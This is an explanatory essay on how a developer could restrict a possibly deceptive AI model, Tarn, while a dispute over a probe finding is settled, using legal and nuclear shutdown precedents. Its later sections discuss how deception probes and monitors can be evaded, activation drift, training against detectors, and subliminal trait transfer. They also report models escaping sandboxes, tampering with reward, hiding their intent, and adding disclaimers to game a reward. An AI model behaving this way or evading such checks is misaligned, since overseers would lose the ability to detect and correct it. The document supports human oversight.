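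If each of the four requirements must be met separately, and "likely" means more than 50%, a finding with a 30% probability fails the first requirement, however great the harm. Lawyers disagree about whether each must be met separately. *United States Supreme Court Tightens Standard for Preliminary and Permanent Injunctions* (2008), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, described the Court as rejecting the "sliding scale", under which a strong showing on one requirement can make up for a weaker showing on another. Justice Ginsburg wrote in dissent that the Court had never rejected the sliding scale and had not done so in this case.

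The sonar case is also an awkward precedent for a new AI model. Roberts thought it relevant that the Navy had held such exercises in those waters for 40 years, so their effects were not completely unknown, whereas Tarn has existed in its present form for a few weeks. Ginsburg objected that the Navy would finish its environmental study a month after the last exercise, too late to influence any of them. Northmere has the same problem, because the experiments will finish a week after Tarn's training ends.

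European competition law requires less certainty about the accusation. Under Article 8 of Regulation 1/2003, the European Commission can order interim measures if it finds an infringement "prima facie", or at first sight, and there is an urgent risk of serious and irreparable damage to competition. In 2019 it imposed such measures on Broadcom, a chip maker whose contracts pushed six manufacturers of television boxes and internet routers to buy almost exclusively from it. Broadcom argued that the Commission could not act while there was a serious dispute about whether the company had broken the law. The European Commission's *Case AT.40608* (2019) rejected this argument because any dominant company could then block interim measures just by disputing the accusation.

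According to the European Commission, "serious doubts" about the legality of the conduct are enough for an interim order, and the infringement need not be probable. But there must be a tangible risk of harm that the final decision could no longer repair. The Commission also compared how easily each outcome could be reversed. Broadcom could restore the clauses if it won, whereas competitors that left the market were unlikely to return. Broadcom could still sell the same chips to the same customers in the meantime, so the order resembled a partial hold.

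The Commission rarely uses this power. According to the law firm DeBandt, its previous attempt, against the data company IMS Health in 2001, failed when the EU's General Court suspended the order and the Commission later withdrew it. In June 2026 the Commission issued its second order under the regulation, telling Meta to restore rival AI assistants' free access to WhatsApp.

The European test suits disputed findings better than a strict reading of the American one. A developer that had to show that a finding was probably true could not act on one with a 30% chance of being true. It would keep Tarn's agents running at an expected cost of about $15 million a week to avoid an expected cost of about $3.5 million.

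### Irreversible steps and the value of waiting

So far the rule has treated each day separately. But Northmere expects to know much more in six weeks, and it may be unable to undo some of what it does before then. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed this kind of choice in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). A developer that leaves land wild can still build on it later, but cannot bring the wilderness back after building. Arrow and Fisher showed that if better information may arrive later, the expected benefits of building now must exceed the expected costs by some margin to justify it, even for someone indifferent to risk. That margin is the option value, the value of still being able to choose after learning more.

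Suppose Northmere wants Tarn to rewrite the software that controls access to its servers. If Tarn is aligned, the job is worth $10 million. If it is misaligned, it will leave a hidden way in that nobody will find in time, at a cost of $20 million. At p = 30%, the expected value of starting today is about $1.1 million, so under the basic rule Northmere should go ahead.

Now suppose the independent replication will be ready in a week, and Northmere goes ahead only if it fails. There is a 63% chance that Tarn is sound and the replication fails, and a 6% chance that it fails even though Tarn is misaligned. Waiting is therefore worth about 0.63 × $10 million − 0.06 × $20 million, or roughly $5.1 million. Northmere should wait unless a week's delay to the job costs more than the difference, about $4 million.

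If a restriction preserves an option worth v a day, the threshold falls from c/(c + h) to (c − v)/(c + h). For Tarn's training, an option value of $2.3 million a week would be enough to justify a hold after the first probe result. Training probably does not have that much option value, because Northmere can save a copy of Tarn now and return to it if the finding is confirmed, though it would then have to repeat the later weeks. Flawed code that has spread through the company's systems is much harder to remove, and if Northmere published Tarn's parameters, it could never recall them.

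Waiting has option value only if someone runs the experiments. A hold that kept researchers away from Tarn along with everyone else would defeat its purpose. A restriction can also do permanent damage. Hospital Products filed for bankruptcy two months after the injunction, and Posner accepted that a court should consider the harm of pushing a company into insolvency. A small developer might not survive six weeks without its only product.

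### Who chooses the numbers

The most obvious objection is that p itself is in dispute, so each team can pick a prior probability that gives the answer it wants. If the interpretability team starts from 10% instead of 5%, its estimate rises to 47% after the first result, and it wants to stop training too. If the second team starts from 1%, its estimate rises to 7.5%, and it would restrict nothing.

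With this calculation, each team at least has to state what it assumes. With a prior of 5%, p falls below the threshold for internal use only if more than 42% of sound models would produce a result like Tarn's. The second team may well believe that, and Northmere can check by running the probe on other models. The estimate would be imprecise, but still more useful than a figure someone chose after seeing the result. For example, if a probe fired on 10 of 13 model organisms (Cooney and colleagues built 13), its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 92%.

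Northmere could also set the prior, the error rates and the thresholds before any probe fires, when neither team knows which model these will affect. During a dispute, a reviewer with no stake in the training run would then only have to decide which side of a threshold p was on, which often won't require the teams to agree on p. If one team says 15% and the other says 30%, both should still restrict internal use and nothing else.

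h is harder to estimate. A critic can say that a misaligned frontier model might kill everyone, which makes h so large that any suspicion justifies a hold. Even a modest ratio can have this effect. With a prior of 5%, any ratio above 19 puts the threshold below the prior, which would mean Northmere should have restricted Tarn before anyone tested it.

h covers only the harm that this hold would avoid while it lasts. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, and a misaligned Tarn, left in internal use, has a one in 100,000 chance of causing it on any given day. Then h is $10 million a day, or 14 times the cost of stopping the coding agents, and the threshold is about 7%. If the chance is one in a million, the threshold rises to about 42%. Nobody can measure a probability that small, so a person who wants a hold can always justify one by assuming a higher probability.

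For this reason, the rule needs a minimum standard of evidence that no estimate of harm can override. The Commission applies one version by refusing to consider "purely hypothetical" damage, and US nuclear rules similarly distinguish adequate evidence from mere suspicion. Northmere might require a result at least five times as likely from a misaligned model as from a sound one, on a test with previously measured error rates. Tarn's result, which is eight times as likely, would qualify if the assumed error rates were correct.

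A minimum standard will sometimes, perhaps often, prevent a hold on a dangerous model that researchers cannot yet test well. But people who think frontier models in general are too dangerous to train have an argument for a limit on all developers, like the one Pachocki proposed, and a disputed probe result on a single model adds little to that argument.

A series of weak findings could also make a temporary restriction permanent. If each test has a 10% chance of wrongly flagging a sound model and the tests are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten tests will flag it. A team determined to stop Tarn could keep building tests until one flagged it, then do the same when the first restriction ended.

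Northmere can prevent much of this by requiring teams to register every test before they run it and by counting the tests that don't fire. Starting from 5%, one test that fires and two that don't leave p at about 2%. Northmere should also take into account the outcome of an earlier dispute. If six weeks of experiments clear Tarn and lower p to 1%, another firing by an equally good probe raises p to only 7.5%, which is too low to justify any restriction. Repeating the old probe should not count as new evidence. If independent tests keep firing, p will rise past the thresholds again, and a long restriction is then the right response.

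A time limit gives some further protection. Article 8 orders apply for a specified period, and the Commission can renew them only as far as necessary. The order against Broadcom was to last three years, or less if the Commission closed the case sooner. The order against Meta runs until the final decision, and the European Commission acknowledges in *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) that antitrust investigations have no legal deadline.

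## Who can order a stop: nuclear stop-work authority and shutdown rules

A threshold for action helps only if someone has the power to act on it. At Northmere, the interpretability researchers know most about the probe result, but the executives who could stop Tarn would also have to answer for the cost. The American nuclear industry has dealt with this problem for decades. Its rules allow workers, quality inspectors and the federal regulator to stop an activity, and in some situations they require a plant to shut down even if no one orders it.

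### Workers and quality inspectors

Contractors do much of the work at the US Department of Energy's sites. *Worker Safety and Health Program* (eCFR, 2006), a federal regulation, lets their workers refuse a task if they reasonably believe that it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical harm and that there is too little time to go through the normal channels. Workers may also stop work when they discover that employees are exposed to imminent danger or another serious hazard. The contractor may not punish them for doing either.

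A worker can refuse a task based on a reasonable belief that it is dangerous, even if that belief turns out to be wrong. But workers must use their stop-work authority "in a justifiable and responsible manner" and follow the site's approved procedures. The rule protects only workers, so it would not cover a hazard that threatened only customers or the public.

Northmere's probe result would not meet the urgency test. It came from 1,000 tasks, and neither team expects a disaster before the next meeting. The test would better fit a case in which a researcher learns at 6 p.m. that Tarn will start rewriting the company's access-control software at 7 p.m.

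Power reactors also have quality-assurance staff, who check other people's work. *Quality Assurance Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants and Fuel Reprocessing Plants*, usually called Appendix B, requires these staff to have enough authority to identify problems and verify the solutions, and "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations". Nobody may inspect their own work. One item on a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) checklist is whether the quality manager ranks at least as high as the most senior manager directly responsible for the work.

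A plant's owner can write a general power to stop work into its own programme, although Appendix B does not spell one out. The programme for Fermi 3, a proposed reactor in Michigan, gives quality staff and inspectors the authority and responsibility to stop work that departs from approved procedures or may endanger safety. Owners can also set hold points, which are stages of a job where work must stop until a designated inspector agrees that it can continue.

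### Orders that take effect at once

The NRC can order a plant to shut down. The owner can normally contest an order before it takes effect, but the NRC can make it effective immediately if public health, safety or interest requires this, or if the violation was wilful. eCFR's *§ 2.202 Orders* sets out the procedure:

1. The NRC states the violations, "potentially hazardous conditions" or other facts behind the order, and its reasons for immediate effect.
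2. The owner answers under oath, normally within 20 days, and may demand a hearing.
3. With the answer or sooner, the owner may ask a presiding officer to set aside the immediate effect. It must argue, with affidavits or other evidence, that the order lacks adequate evidence and rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error".
4. The NRC's staff reply within five days.
5. The presiding officer decides "expeditiously" and may not suspend the order in the meantime. Even if the officer sides with the owner, the order stays in force until the commissioners decide otherwise.

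The owner must produce evidence first, but the NRC's staff must then persuade the officer that adequate evidence supports the order. When the NRC proposed the procedure, it argued that a fast hearing would properly balance the interests of the government and the order's recipient.

In practice "expeditiously" can mean weeks. On 10 December 2004, NRC staff suspended two radioactive-materials licences held by Safety Light, a Pennsylvania company, with immediate effect. The company asked to have the immediate effect set aside, and the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Memorandum and Order* (2005) denied the request on 24 January, 45 days after the suspension. Northmere's experiments would take 42 days, so a review at that pace would come too late to help it.

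The standard of evidence is easier to adopt. Tarn's result would probably count as more than mere suspicion, because the probe fired four times as often as its measured false-alarm rate predicts. The second team would call the result an error. A rule like § 2.202 would let the team raise that objection immediately, but Tarn would stay restricted while someone considered it.

### Shutdown clocks

A reactor's licence includes technical specifications, which are written limits on how the plant may run. eCFR's *§ 50.36 Technical specifications* describes several kinds, including safety limits on physical quantities that matter for keeping radioactivity contained. If the plant exceeds a safety limit, the operator must shut the reactor down and may not restart it without the NRC's permission.

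Limiting conditions for operation set the minimum performance of the equipment that a nuclear plant needs to run safely. When equipment falls below the minimum, the operator must shut down the reactor or take a remedial action that the plant's technical specifications permit. The specifications often let the plant keep running for a fixed time while engineers repair the fault.

A general clause applies when the operator cannot meet the condition or carry out the permitted action. In wording that the NRC used in 1980, the operator had to bring the plant at least to the following states:

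| Time since the clause began to apply | Required state |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | Hot standby |
| 7 hours | Hot shutdown |
| 37 hours | Cold shutdown |

In a pressurised water reactor, the most common type in the US, the chain reaction has stopped in all three shutdown states, which differ in how far the plant has cooled. The operator can stop the shutdown sequence if repairs allow the plant to run under one of the permitted actions. Any time limit on that action runs from when someone first discovered the fault, so starting repairs late does not extend it.

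When the time limit expires, the plant therefore goes to a safe state by default. Nobody has to prove that the faulty equipment would have caused an accident, and no manager has to choose between safety and revenue at that point. An operator who wants to keep the plant running has to fix the fault. At Northmere, by contrast, Tarn keeps working unless someone intervenes.

### Davis-Besse

A shutdown clock works well when everyone agrees that equipment is broken. In 2001 the NRC had to decide what to do about a fault it suspected but had not seen. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by GAO, the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, reconstructs what happened.

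That spring, inspectors at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found large cracks in nozzles, the tubes that pass through the lid of a reactor vessel. Some cracks ran around the nozzle, so it could snap off and let cooling water escape. In August the NRC wrote to the owners of 12 reactors that had similar cracks or were highly susceptible to them. It asked them either to plan to inspect the nozzles by 31 December or to explain why the reactor would be safe until a later inspection. An inspection required shutting the reactor down.

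FirstEnergy, which owned the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to keep it running until its refuelling shutdown on 31 March 2002. The NRC had strong grounds to suspect a leak, because all six of the other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked nozzles and leaks. A FirstEnergy manager agreed that Davis-Besse probably did too. On 21 November 2001 the NRC's staff sent the commissioners a draft order that would have shut the plant by the end of the year. Eight days later the director in charge accepted a shutdown on 16 February, provided that FirstEnergy took extra precautions. That was 47 days after the NRC's original deadline and 43 days before the date FirstEnergy wanted.

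The plant closed on 16 February. Nuclear Engineering International reports that FirstEnergy told the NRC on 27 February about cracks in three nozzles. On 7 March the company found a hole the size of a pineapple in the reactor's lid. Boric acid in the leaking water had eaten through about six inches of steel, probably over several years. Only a steel lining less than a third of an inch thick remained, which engineers had never meant to hold back the pressure. It was bulging and showed signs of cracking. If it had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted. The plant did not reopen until March 2004.

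The NRC's Inspector General, Hubert Bell, investigated the delay and made five findings in December 2002. The commission's chairman reproduced and answered them in Meserve (2003), *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel*. Bell concluded that the delay was "driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on FirstEnergy. He also found that the NRC seemed to have informally adopted an unreasonably high standard, requiring "absolute proof of a safety problem" before it would shut down a plant.

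Bell also found that no scientific analysis supported the 31 December deadline. The staff had chosen it to give owners five months to prepare, and they had no good answer when others asked why it was any safer than 1 January. Any date for a restriction on Tarn could be challenged in the same way, because a model is about as dangerous on day 42 as on day 43.

Meserve and his fellow commissioners rejected nearly all of this. The staff had agreed unanimously that the cracks posed no significant safety concern before 16 February, and the inspection confirmed their predicted size and type. The NRC did not need absolute proof to issue an order based on a lack of reasonable assurance of safety, and the commissioners had no doubt that it would have issued one if FirstEnergy had failed to justify the later date. Nobody at the NRC knew about the hole, so the commissioners called judging the decision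 by it "Monday-morning quarterbacking". They did accept that the staff should have written down their reasons earlier.

Meserve is right that a fair review should judge the staff on what they knew. But the staff could only estimate the risks they had thought of, and the inspection they agreed to postpone revealed the rest. Stopping to look is worth more than the original suspicion suggests, because people may find a problem that neither side was arguing about. Northmere's experiments might likewise show that Tarn is honest with its overseers but has some other fault.

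GAO found in 2004 that the NRC had no guidance for deciding whether to shut a plant. The agency had instead used its guidance for licence changes, which it did not always follow. GAO judged the NRC's risk estimate too low, but even that estimate exceeded the level the agency normally accepted. The records were so thin that GAO could not tell whether the decision had been reasonable. GAO also described a "Catch-22" in which the NRC thought it needed proof of a leak to order a shutdown, but could not get the proof unless the plant shut down. The NRC rejected GAO's recommendation to write specific guidance for such decisions.

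By 2004 the NRC had ordered an operating power plant to shut down only once in 28 years, at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania in 1987, after it discovered control-room staff asleep on duty. The NRC has more influence than this record suggests, since the draft order probably helped persuade FirstEnergy to give up six weeks of operation. But a shutdown power is a weak threat if the agency almost never uses it, and a plant's owner can reasonably expect to bargain over the shutdown date.

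### Who should be able to stop Tarn

Northmere could give the power to stop Tarn to several people or bodies. The table below gives rough judgments about each of them.

| Who orders the stop | Speed | Knowledge of the finding | Independence from the training run | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any researcher | Minutes | High for those who made the finding, low for others | Low, because managers control pay and promotion | Careless or tactical stops, or fear of using the power |
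| Safety team | Hours | High | Depends on whom its head reports to | Defends its own tools and findings |
| Board committee | Days | Low, and mostly through management | Moderate | Defers to the chief executive |
| Outside evaluator | Hours if based in the company, otherwise days | Depends on access | High, unless the company can end its contract | Conflicts of interest, such as work for a competitor |
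| Regulator | Weeks | Low at first | High from the company, lower from politicians | Political pressure to stop a model or to leave it alone |

The people who can act fastest have the least independence, so it is not enough to give only one group the power to order a stop. A regulator would be a poor choice to order the first stop, even if the law allowed it. The NRC took from the spring of 2001 until late November to draft an order against Davis-Besse, even though it already had inspectors working at the plant. They had seen boric acid on the reactor's lid and clogging the air monitors, but did not realise what it could mean. An evaluator based inside Northmere could make the same mistake if it saw Tarn's transcripts without understanding the probe.

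Outside evaluators have one advantage over Northmere's staff in that their careers do not depend on Tarn's release. Casper and his co-authors found no documented response to most of the serious findings that outsiders published. An evaluator with the power to order a stop would not have to rely on the company to respond. But an evaluator that Northmere chooses, pays and can replace may hesitate to use that power.

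Giving every researcher this power risks misuse, but the harm depends mostly on how long one person's stop can last. Suppose that 100 researchers have the power and each orders one mistaken stop every two years, or 50 a year in total. If each stop halts Tarn's coding work for four hours, it costs about $120,000, and all 50 cost about $6 million a year, slightly more than one week's full hold. If each lasts a week, they cost $250 million a year. Northmere can therefore let many people order short stops, but should let very few order long ones.

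### How a short stop becomes a longer one

Northmere could combine these powers by requiring a more senior person, and better evidence, each time a stop is extended:

1. Any researcher may pause a stated activity for four hours. The researcher needs a reasonable belief that it poses a serious hazard and that normal reporting would be too slow, and must write down the evidence and what has to stop.
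2. Within those four hours, a safety lead on call either lifts the stop or extends it for up to 72 hours. The lead needs adequate evidence to extend it, must belong to neither side of the dispute and must not report to the head of training.
3. Within the 72 hours, a panel with at least one member from outside the company hears both sides. It can extend the stop until adjudication ends if the probability of misalignment exceeds the threshold for that activity.
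4. Managers may appeal to a board committee, but the restriction stays in force while the committee considers the appeal.

If the safety lead does not answer, the decision passes to a deputy and then to the chief executive, and the activity stays paused until one of them lifts the stop in writing. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, an unanswered alarm is also a reason to pause, but the activity continues while people investigate. When a researcher raises the alarm, the activity should stop before the investigation starts, because the researcher has already judged the matter urgent.

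Suppose the researcher learns that Tarn will start work on the access-control software at seven, and she pauses the job. By ten, the safety lead has reviewed the probe result and extended the stop to all of Tarn's coding work. Three days later, the panel hears both teams and, using the earlier figures, puts the probability at about 30%, which is high enough to keep the coding agents off but not to stop training. By then, Northmere has lost at most $2.3 million.

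Without the urgent job, the researcher should have taken the probe result directly to the safety lead, because the four-hour stop is only for emergencies. No one should be able to stop the same activity twice on the same evidence. Otherwise, a determined researcher could keep Tarn switched off four hours at a time.

Researchers may also be too afraid to use the power. GAO reports that Davis-Besse's programme for letting employees raise safety concerns without fear of retaliation had several weaknesses. One worker had to repair an air conditioner without a respirator even though he worried about breathing in boric acid residue. Staff also did not always log equipment problems, because whoever found a problem often had to solve it. A researcher who stops Tarn should not have to run six weeks of experiments on top of her normal job.

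Legal protection would help. A Department of Energy (DOE) guide lists a federal law that bars retaliation against employees who report nuclear safety violations or refuse to take part in them. Northmere could promise its researchers the same protection, but a company's promise would protect them less than a right to complain to an outside authority. Rehearsals might help more, because someone who has already stopped a model in a drill will probably find it easier to stop one on a busy evening.

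### Where a model differs from a reactor

A shutdown clock assumes that the plant has a safe state to go to, which is only partly true even for a reactor. NRC's *Issue 59* compares shutting down with continuing to run when some of the equipment for a safe shutdown is already faulty. Shutting down can interrupt the supply of feedwater, which the reactor turns into steam, and so make the faulty equipment necessary. The NRC's data show 0.58 losses of feedwater per reactor per year, or a chance of about 1.1% in any one week. If shutting down had more than a 1.1% chance of causing a loss of feedwater, it would be riskier than running for another week, other things being equal.

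A half-trained model is in one respect easier to make safe than a reactor, because Tarn's parameters do nothing in storage when Northmere pauses training. Stopping internal use is more complicated, because code that Tarn has already written keeps running and engineers may switch to another model that nobody has examined. Northmere would need to decide in advance who or what takes over each of Tarn's jobs, just as reactor operators know the steps to cold shutdown before they need them.

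Northmere can also avoid the problem GAO described. Nobody could inspect the nozzles at Davis-Besse while the reactor was running, but researchers can experiment on a copy of Tarn while the original keeps running. Northmere therefore does not need to stop Tarn to learn the truth, but it may have reason to stop it because of the harm Tarn might do during the six weeks this will take.

Operating limits are harder to transfer to AI models. A reactor's limits come from a safety analysis. In an example from an NRC document, the analysis assumes a maximum pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch, so that pressure becomes the limit. No comparable analysis shows what probe score would make a model dangerous.

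Even a precise limit can miss the hazard. Davis-Besse's limit allowed up to one gallon a minute of leakage from an unidentified source. FirstEnergy later estimated that the nozzle beside the hole had leaked 0.025 gallons a minute, one-fortieth of the limit. Throughout this period the NRC rated the plant a good performer and therefore inspected it less.

Even if Northmere cannot write limits for Tarn's aims, it could write them for its own monitoring. One kind of limiting condition in § 50.36 covers instruments that warn the control room when the barrier around the coolant is deteriorating. Northmere's equivalent would be a rule that Tarn may work on sensitive systems only while the company has a working way to detect deception.

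Under such a rule, Northmere could start a time limit without settling the dispute. If the second team is right, the company has no working detector for tasks that involve monitoring or audits, and if the first team is right, Tarn should not be on sensitive systems anyway.

This approach could ban too much. Lie detectors did badly in Cooney and colleagues' tests, so a rule that required a reliable one might keep every frontier model off sensitive systems indefinitely. Northmere would need a permitted remedial action, such as having an engineer review everything Tarn writes until the probe works or something better replaces it. It may not have enough engineers to review 2,000 long tasks a week, and any tasks they couldn't review would have to stop.

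## What to restrict in training and internal use

If there is a 30% chance that Tarn intends to deceive its overseers, the earlier calculation supports stopping its coding work inside Northmere and letting its training continue. That calculation covered only two options for each activity, a full hold or no restriction. Northmere can also pause part of the training run, go back to an earlier copy of Tarn, or take Tarn off only some jobs. Some of these less disruptive measures are worth taking at probabilities too low to justify a full hold.

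### Options for the training run

Stopping the run is the simplest option. It keeps Tarn as it was when the probe fired, but it costs $20 million a week, or $120 million by the time the experiments finish.

A developer can instead pause only reinforcement learning and carry on with other training, such as teaching a new network to predict text. Tarn's current run consists entirely of reinforcement learning, so for Northmere this would mean stopping the run. But a run uses many environments, each with a set of tasks, the tools the model may use and a program that scores the result. Northmere could pause the riskiest environments and keep the rest, as Anthropic did in the summer of 2026.

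Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives some reason to think that restrictions should target training environments. The company deliberately trained a large model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could cheat. In simulations, the model then broke out of its sandbox (a sealed computing environment), attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less. The experiment doesn't show how much harm a few bad environments would do, because it concentrated faults that a normal training run contains only in part, and another language model simulated all the systems under attack.

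Northmere could also go back to a checkpoint, a copy of the model's parameters saved earlier in the run. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks where nobody had mentioned one. The model was also adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic returned to a checkpoint from three days earlier, changed the environments and resumed training.

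To do the same, Northmere would need to know when Tarn's problem began, which it could find out by running the probe on each week's checkpoint. If the hits jumped from about 10 to 40 per 1,000 tasks after week 3, going back to the week 3 checkpoint would discard two weeks of training, worth $40 million. If the earliest checkpoint already produced 40 hits per 1,000 tasks, this run did not cause them and going back would not remove them.

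The last option is to continue unchanged and keep the week-5 checkpoint in storage. If the experiments then confirm the finding, Northmere returns to week 5 six weeks late, and the delay costs $120 million, the same as stopping now. Northmere pays this only if the finding is true, so if that has a 30% chance, the expected cost of delay is $36 million. The remaining risk is what Tarn does with its tools during those weeks.

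A partial hold may be better than a full hold or no hold. With the earlier figures, a full hold on training costs $20 million a week and avoids $40 million of harm a week if the finding is true. Suppose pausing only the riskier environments costs $5 million and avoids $20 million. The partial hold is then better than no hold when p exceeds 5/(5 + 20), or 20%. A full hold costs another $15 million and avoids another $20 million, so it is better than the partial hold only when p exceeds 15/(15 + 20), or about 43%. At 30%, Northmere should pause the riskier environments and let the others run.

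### Preserving the evidence

Northmere should save the evidence before choosing any of these options, because further training changes the activations that the finding is about. The probe's score is σ(w · h + b), and its weights w stay fixed while Tarn's activations h change.

Suppose that when Tarn plans to deceive someone, w · h is 4, and that b is −1. The score is σ(3), or about 0.95, which exceeds a threshold of 0.9. If training turns the activation pattern h 60 degrees away from w without weakening it, w · h falls to 2 and the score falls to σ(1), or about 0.73. The probe no longer flags the plan to deceive, although the plan is as strong as before.

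*The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque et al., 2026) found that when a model was trained with reinforcement learning on coding tasks it could cheat on, its activations could drift until a deception probe stopped working. This could happen whether or not the training penalised the model for setting off the probe. If Tarn's score falls in week 8, Tarn may have become more honest or the probe may have stopped working, and neither team could tell which from the score alone.

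Northmere should therefore keep:

- Tarn's parameters from the moment the probe fired, the weekly checkpoints and the software that runs them
- the 1,000 transcripts with their activations, instructions and tool responses
- the environments and scoring programs in the versions the run used
- the probe's weights, constant and threshold, and the examples it learned from

Someone on neither team should hold these files, along with a digital fingerprint of each, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. OpenAI's September guidelines recommend write-once storage for agents' transcripts. According to The Indian Express, this is meant to make investigations reliable and prevent accidental edits. Someone might also try to steal the saved parameters, so very few accounts should have access to them.

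OpenAI has already used records of this kind to test new monitoring. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes how OpenAI replayed the activity that led to the Hugging Face break-in with the new monitoring switched on. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the point of the original breach. However, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) warns in a footnote that a model may not repeat the same misbehaviour in a replay, because its outputs are partly random and researchers can't rebuild the original environment perfectly. Northmere should therefore keep the original activations as well as the means to generate new ones.

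### Training against the probe

Northmere's engineers might want to solve the problem by penalising Tarn whenever the probe fires. The reward for a task would then be something like

R = r − λs − βD

Here r is the ordinary task score, s is the probe's score, and D measures how far the model's behaviour has moved from where it started. λ and β set the size of the two penalties. Tarn can lower s, and so raise R, either by becoming honest or by deceiving people in a way the probe doesn't detect, and training rewards both equally.

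OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that when OpenAI penalised models for "bad thoughts" in their written reasoning, most of the misbehaviour continued and the models hid their intent.

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested the same idea with a detector that reads activations. When models learned from answers they generated during training, some learned to evade the detector and deceived in more than 85% of cases. Models trained this way became honest if the detector caught enough lies or if the penalty for moving away from the starting model was large enough. When models learned instead from a fixed set of answers, deception stayed below 25% at realistic levels of detector accuracy.

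Taufeeque and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2026. The penalty pushed some models towards cheating with a written justification that did not set off the probe, but a strong penalty combined with a large β could produce honest models. Training against a probe can work, and Northmere may want to try it one day. But these researchers could check whether their models were lying, whereas Northmere's teams disagree about whether Tarn is. If this training stopped Tarn from setting off the probe, the teams would lose their main evidence without learning whether it had been right.

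During adjudication, nobody should use the probe's output in training, even indirectly. For example, suppose Northmere repeats the run five times and keeps a version that the probe clears. If all five versions are misaligned and the probe misses 20% of misaligned models, there is a 67% chance that it clears at least one, assuming the misses are independent.

A written ban may not be enough to prevent a prohibited kind of training. Anthropic tries hard to avoid training on models' written reasoning, but in spring 2026 it found that it had accidentally done so in a fraction of its runs. It traced the error to several misconfigurations and added technical safeguards. When it later built a classifier to monitor training environments, it modified the design so that training would not reward models for evading the classifier.

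### Data for a successor

Developers often use one model's outputs to train the next, and a disputed model might pass on its faults this way even if the outputs look harmless. Cloud and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the effect in *Subliminal Learning*. They told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything except numbers in the required format, then trained a fresh copy of the same model, the "student", on what remained. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training.

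They repeated the experiment with a teacher that had become misaligned from earlier training on insecure code. This time they also filtered out numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. The student gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of open-ended questions, while the original model gave none.

A short calculation helps to explain this. Suppose the teacher's parameters differ from the student's by a small change Δ. On any input, their outputs differ by about JΔ, where the matrix J describes how outputs respond to parameters. If training reduces the squared difference between the outputs, one small step moves the student in the direction JᵀJΔ. To see whether this is towards the teacher, take the product with Δ:

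Δᵀ(JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

The product is never negative, so the step can't move the student further from the teacher in this sense, whatever the input is about. Cloud and colleagues proved a more general version of this result.

The argument assumes that teacher and student start from the same parameters, and in the experiments the effect mostly disappeared when they came from different base models. The traits were also simple, and the students trained on little besides the teacher's data. Nobody has shown that a subtle intention to deceive would pass from one model to another through the mixed data of a frontier training run. But if Northmere builds Tarn's successor from the same base model, it will be in the situation where the effect is strongest, and reading the data for suspicious content won't protect it. Northmere should label everything Tarn has written since the run began and keep it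 out of other models' training until the dispute ends.

### Ranking internal uses

The danger of internal use depends more on what Tarn can affect than on how often Northmere uses it. The table ranks four kinds of internal use from least to most dangerous and gives a suggested rule for each, assuming a probability of about 30% that Tarn is misaligned.

| Internal use | What Tarn can affect | Rule during adjudication |
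|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | What the reader believes | Allow, except about its own case or the company's security |
| Writing code that a person reviews | Software, if the reviewer misses a flaw | Allow only as much as people can review properly |
| Running long autonomous tasks | Files and systems, before anyone looks | Stop |
| Training or evaluating other models | Later models, and the evidence about them | Stop immediately and restore last |

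The second rule is harder to follow than it looks because, as OpenAI noted in 2025, a person can't practically review more than 10,000 lines of complex code written by a better programmer. Northmere would have to limit Tarn to changes short enough for an engineer to understand, and let it start each change only after someone has approved the previous one.

If Northmere keeps the long tasks and monitors them more closely instead, some may still run unmonitored. METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that evaluate AI safety, examined OpenAI's internal monitoring system in the summer of 2026. They estimated that only about 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. If the same range applied to Tarn's 2,000 long tasks a week, between 120 and 500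 would run with no monitoring. OpenAI was already expanding its system during the review, so its coverage has probably improved.

The restriction could be described more simply as a return to the research stage of OpenAI's development process. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model moving from sandboxed research to use by employees and then to public release, with a safety review before each step. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring because it is less certain that the model is aligned. It relies more on alignment as the model gains access to more systems. When competent people dispute a model's alignment, the company has less reason to give the model that access, so it makes sense to move the model back to research.

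### Tarn's part in its own investigation

Northmere should not use Tarn to investigate whether Tarn is misaligned. Its researchers could easily overlook this, because they already use Tarn to write code and would naturally ask it to prepare the next probe or summarise the 40 transcripts. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes how a capable model could alter a few numbers in an experiment, hide inconvenient results or lead researchers towards false explanations. Even if Tarn is aligned, its help would be of little use, because the first team would have no reason to trust the result.

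Tarn Chat should not act as a judge either, because it comes from the same model and may have the same fault. An older model from a different base, or one from another developer, would be a better assistant. If it is much weaker, though, the experiments may take longer than six weeks.

Investigators need an exemption from the hold. They should be able to run Tarn in a sandbox with no internet connection, where nothing it writes goes into the company's products or systems. Both teams should have the same access and should list their experiments in advance so that ordinary engineering work doesn't continue under the name of research.

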